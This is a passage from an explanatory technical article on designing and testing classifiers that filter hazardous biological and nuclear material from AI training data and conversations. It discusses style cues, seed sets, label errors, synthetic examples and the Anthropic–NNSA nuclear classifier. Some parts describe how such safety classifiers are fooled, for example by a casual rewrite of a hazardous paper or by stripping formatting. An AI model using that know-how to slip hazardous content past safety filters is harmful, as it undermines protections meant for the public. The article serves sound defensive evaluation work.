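One such pair is the routine virology paper and a casual rewrite with the same information. The invented classifier from earlier sections, trained with random web pages as negatives, scores them 0.998 and 0.28. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags only the original, though both are equally hazardous. For this classifier, journal style multiplies a document's density ratio by about 1,580 and hazardous detail by about 1,500, so style matters slightly more than hazard. With ordinary virology papers as negatives, journal style has no effect and hazardous detail multiplies the ratio by 28.5.

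A developer can run the style test entirely on harmless documents, as in the experiment with web pages rewritten as Wikipedia articles. If a language model does the rewriting, the new versions also share features of that model's writing. The developer can control for this by having the same model rewrite each document twice, once in a new style and once in the document's original style.

Formatting alone can change a detector's verdict. In one case, Kirichenko removed the emphasis markers from a text without changing its wording. The software then counted different lines as headings, and every detector to which the test applied switched from a confident "machine" to "human".

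Classifiers for the same task can also respond to the same change in opposite ways. Kirichenko had language models write on fixed tasks under different instructions and scored the texts with four detectors. The change in instructions lowered three detectors' scores and raised the fourth's. A developer has to test the classifier that will do the filtering, since results from a similar one may not carry over.

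The reverse test keeps the style and changes the content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on a classifier for users' requests, cites a 2020 study by Kaushik and colleagues, who used this method on ordinary text tasks. They revised documents just enough to reverse the correct label. Classifiers trained on either the originals or the revisions failed on the other set.

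Deleting hazardous detail from a test document is safer than adding it, because deletion creates no new hazardous text. A specialist removes the hazardous detail from a positive document and leaves everything else in place. If the score hardly falls, the classifier was responding to the surrounding material. The developer can then add some of the edited documents to the training data as hard negatives and keep the others for testing.

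### Swapping one seed set

A developer can see which decisions depend on the negatives by training two classifiers with the same positives but different negatives and running both on the same corpus. Specialists then need to read only the documents on which the classifiers disagree, such as the virology paper and the forum post in the invented example.

Both classifiers should remove the same share of the corpus. Otherwise, some of their disagreements will come from different thresholds, not different seeds. Rathi and Radford did this when they compared classifiers of varying quality, setting each to flag exactly 20 percent of the tokens. The developer should also measure how often two classifiers disagree when they are trained on the same seeds with different random settings, because some disagreement will occur by chance.

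*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, extended the comparison to the trained model. A generator trained only on images that a model had labelled safe still produced some unsafe ones. Because the labeller may have missed unsafe images, the researchers rebuilt the training set under stricter and different definitions of "safe" and retrained from scratch. The unsafe output persisted, which is evidence that the labeller's misses were not the main cause. The same procedure could help determine whether a language model's remaining hazardous knowledge comes from documents the filter missed, though each comparison requires training another model.

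### Reading the words and the documents

With a fastText classifier, a developer can list the most influential words and check whether each has anything to do with hazard. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) tried to automate this step by training a second classifier to separate genuine cues from spurious ones among words that correlated strongly with a label. Trained on reviews of Kindle books, the second classifier correctly treated "spielberg" and "cinema" as poor evidence that a film is good, and "heartbreaking" and "wonderful" as better evidence.

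Given one spurious word and one genuine word, the classifier would correctly pick out the spurious one about 66 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. That is useful for deciding which words to examine first, but too unreliable for deciding which to remove. Hazardous biology would probably be harder than film reviews, because a word like the name of a pathogen doesn't fit well into either group. It is good evidence of a document's subject but weak evidence of its hazard.

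An encoder has no fixed weight for each word, so the developer can instead delete a word from many documents and measure how much their scores change.

Having specialists label documents near the threshold by hand helps a developer decide whether to move it. If they find that one in ten documents just above the threshold is hazardous, raising the threshold slightly would spare nine harmless documents for each hazardous one let through.

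Hazardous documents with very low scores are much harder to find. In the first section's example, the filter left 200 hazardous documents among the 995,000 it did not flag. A specialist reading the unflagged documents at random would have to read about 5,000 to find a hazardous one, which would take 83 hours at one document a minute.

A second model can narrow the search for the classifier's errors. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents, a stronger model judges each example without seeing the safeguard's decision. An independent review then settles the disagreements and checks a sample of the agreements. The same design would work for a hazardous-text classifier, although the second model might make some of the same mistakes.

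Reviewing cases where the classifier and the label agree prevents a bias in the classifier's favour. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed its remaining failures and concluded that most of the harmful requests the classifier seemed to miss were mislabelled in the benchmarks. That may be right, but a review of failures alone can only improve a classifier's score, because it never examines cases where a wrong label matched a wrong verdict.

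### Labelling within each source

Once a developer has found a source cue, the most direct correction is to label documents within each source by their content. If every source supplies both positives and negatives, the source becomes a much weaker predictor of the label.

Rathi and Radford's medical classifier, a good public example, used 128,000 seed documents. Some were web pages from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus that the researchers later filtered. The rest came in equal shares from seven collections: PubMed, four preprint servers, the books of Project Gutenberg and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each document by its content, whatever its source.

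The definition of "medical" followed the topics of medical exams. It included immunology, virology and neurology, and excluded epidemiology, psychiatry and health policy. An epidemiology paper from the medical preprint server could therefore be a negative example, and an immunology paper from the biology server could be a positive one.

The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.922 on held-out documents from the same mix of sources and 0.941 on a test set of only web pages. This is some evidence that it didn't rely heavily on the format of scientific papers, because a classifier that did should have done worse on web pages. But this was an easier test than Wang and colleagues', because a quarter of the training documents came from the same web corpus. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled both the training and test documents, so the scores measure agreement with Claude, including any mistakes it makes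 consistently.

The web-only test had an advantage over Anthropic's model-written one because its documents came from the corpus that the researchers wanted to filter. In a comparison of token-level classifiers, those with higher scores made better filters when all of them removed the same share of text, but Chen and colleagues' best-scoring classifier didn't help their filter. Two experiments can't establish why the results differed, though we would expect this difference if a test predicts a filter's performance only when the test documents resemble the corpus.

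Labelling by content reduces the source cue but doesn't remove it, because PubMed is presumably still mostly medical and the philosophy encyclopedia mostly not. To balance the sources completely, a developer could weight the seeds so that positives and negatives count equally within each source. If a forum supplied 50 hazardous posts and 5,000 harmless ones, each hazardous post would get a weight of 100, but so would any harmless post labelled hazardous by mistake.

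Even with content labels, an evaluation can miss the filter's errors if it relies on the same classifier. *DETER* used one classifier's scores both to choose which documents to remove and to label held-out web documents as medical or general. If that classifier misses some type of medical writing, the writing stays in the training data and counts as general text in the evaluation. *DETER* also tested its models on PubMed and on biology preprints, which the classifier had not sorted. These tests address part of the problem, but they can't measure how much informal medical writing the classifier missed, because they use only scientific papers.

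### How much wrong labels matter

Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by randomly flipping some of their best token classifier's decisions, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Even before any flips, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. Flipping a share r of its decisions gives an error rate of

0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 5 percent of the decisions raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. Even small increases in the error rate made the filter significantly less effective when the rate was low, but had less effect when it was already high.

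The experiment simulated random errors in the classifier's output, but errors from badly chosen seeds are concentrated in certain types of document. A filter that misses every forum post may let through knowledge that appears nowhere else, whereas one that misses 5 percent of hazardous documents at random lets through a small share of each type.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of bad seeds, because its wrong labels came from a weak classifier and so followed a pattern. Rathi and Radford trained small, weak classifiers on up to half of the labelled data, used them to label the other half, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier did better than the weak one at classifying tokens but consistently worse at classifying whole documents.

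Token classifiers also worked well when trained on crude labels. A classifier trained with every token given its document's label was only slightly worse than one trained on separate token labels, even though many tokens must have been mislabeled. In the documents that the researchers' document classifier flagged as medical, only half of the tokens were medical according to the separate token labels.

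Token classifiers probably tolerate wrong labels better because ordinary phrases appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier learns to ignore them. A document classifier treats each document as one example, so it has fewer chances to average out a mistake. If this explanation is right, token classifiers for hazard would still need hard negatives, so that ordinary virology phrases appear in both seed sets.

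EleutherAI's and Anthropic's filters both score whole documents. On this evidence, developers of such filters shouldn't expect a stronger classifier to correct consistent mistakes in the seed labels.

### Seeds written from rules

Some kinds of hazardous document are so rare or so closely guarded that a developer can't collect enough of them. A language model can write examples from rules instead. The fine-tuned classifier in Anthropic's filtering experiment follows a method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper on screening conversations:

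1. The developers write rules for both harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software paraphrases and translates the examples to increase their variety.
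4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

One model wrote both the harmful and the harmless answers, so authorship did not reveal the label within the generated text. Chen and colleagues' test documents lacked this safeguard. The ordinary text in the last step partly restores the cue, because text the model did not write appears only among the negatives.

The main advantage of rules is that they can cover more hazards. For example, a developer can write rules for radiological and nuclear hazards, which WMDP leaves out, and generate examples of each. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier with 51 subcategories, whose developers generated 33,100 samples with GPT-4. They also generated 3,000 dangerous documents that looked safe and 2,500 safe documents that looked dangerous. The dangerous documents that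 looked safe are particularly useful because hard-negative mining can't supply them.

Rules can also determine a label before the text is written. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which sorts Portuguese legal communications, generates a specification for each document, derives the labels from it by fixed rules and only then generates the text. A document's wording therefore can't influence its label. But a model asked to write hazardous text may produce something vague or wrong that would still be labelled hazardous, so specialists would have to check at least a sample.

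The main drawback of generated requests is their uniform style. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that they tend to be too clean, too explicit and too alike, which inflates test accuracy and teaches a classifier to recognise generated text. The paper also reports that models tended to write longer texts than requested, so a classifier could learn to use length as a cue.

Harmful and harmless requests were generated in pairs with the same topic and vocabulary, so that style would not predict the label. Pairing does not make the seeds resemble real text, so each request was also based on the tone, length and wording of a real or benchmark prompt. EleutherAI's rewritten papers had real content, but most of the rewrites were positives, so their style was not balanced between the two labels.

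In the company's own tests, the smaller HaloGuard model (0.8 billion parameters) averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, ahead of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. This is reasonable evidence that well-constructed synthetic seeds can work. But some of the example prompts came from the training portions of benchmarks. If those included the benchmarks used for testing, the seeds would have resembled the test prompts in style, and the classifier might do worse on prompts in other styles.

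### The nuclear classifier

Seeds are especially hard to collect for nuclear weapons because of secrecy. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the country's nuclear stockpile. The classifier screens conversations with Claude rather than training documents, but its developers faced the same shortage of examples.

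After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had prepared the list at a secrecy level that allowed sharing. Anthropic built the classifier from the list, generated test prompts with known labels and sent the classifier's scores to the NNSA, which confirmed that they matched the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments and repeated the process. It did not disclose whether it had also trained the classifier on model-written prompts.

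The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were worrying. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 4.6 percent, using the same interval as earlier for 1,000 documents. Worrying conversations are rare in real use, so at that rate nearly all the flagged conversations would be harmless.

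Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic first used the classifier on a limited amount of Claude's traffic, where it caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. It also wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A separate system that summarises several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. Anthropic said real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

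This mistake resembles the earlier one with the pandemic news story. A developer can write a rule for harmless news and generate examples of it, but only after thinking of that category. By labelling samples of real text by hand, developers can find categories that nobody thought of.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the nuclear classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is weaker against a training-data filter, which is meant to stop later models from acquiring such knowledge. But it also applies to model-written seeds, because a model can't deliberately include facts it doesn't know. The positive examples it generates can therefore cover every category in the rules and still lack the most dangerous material in each.
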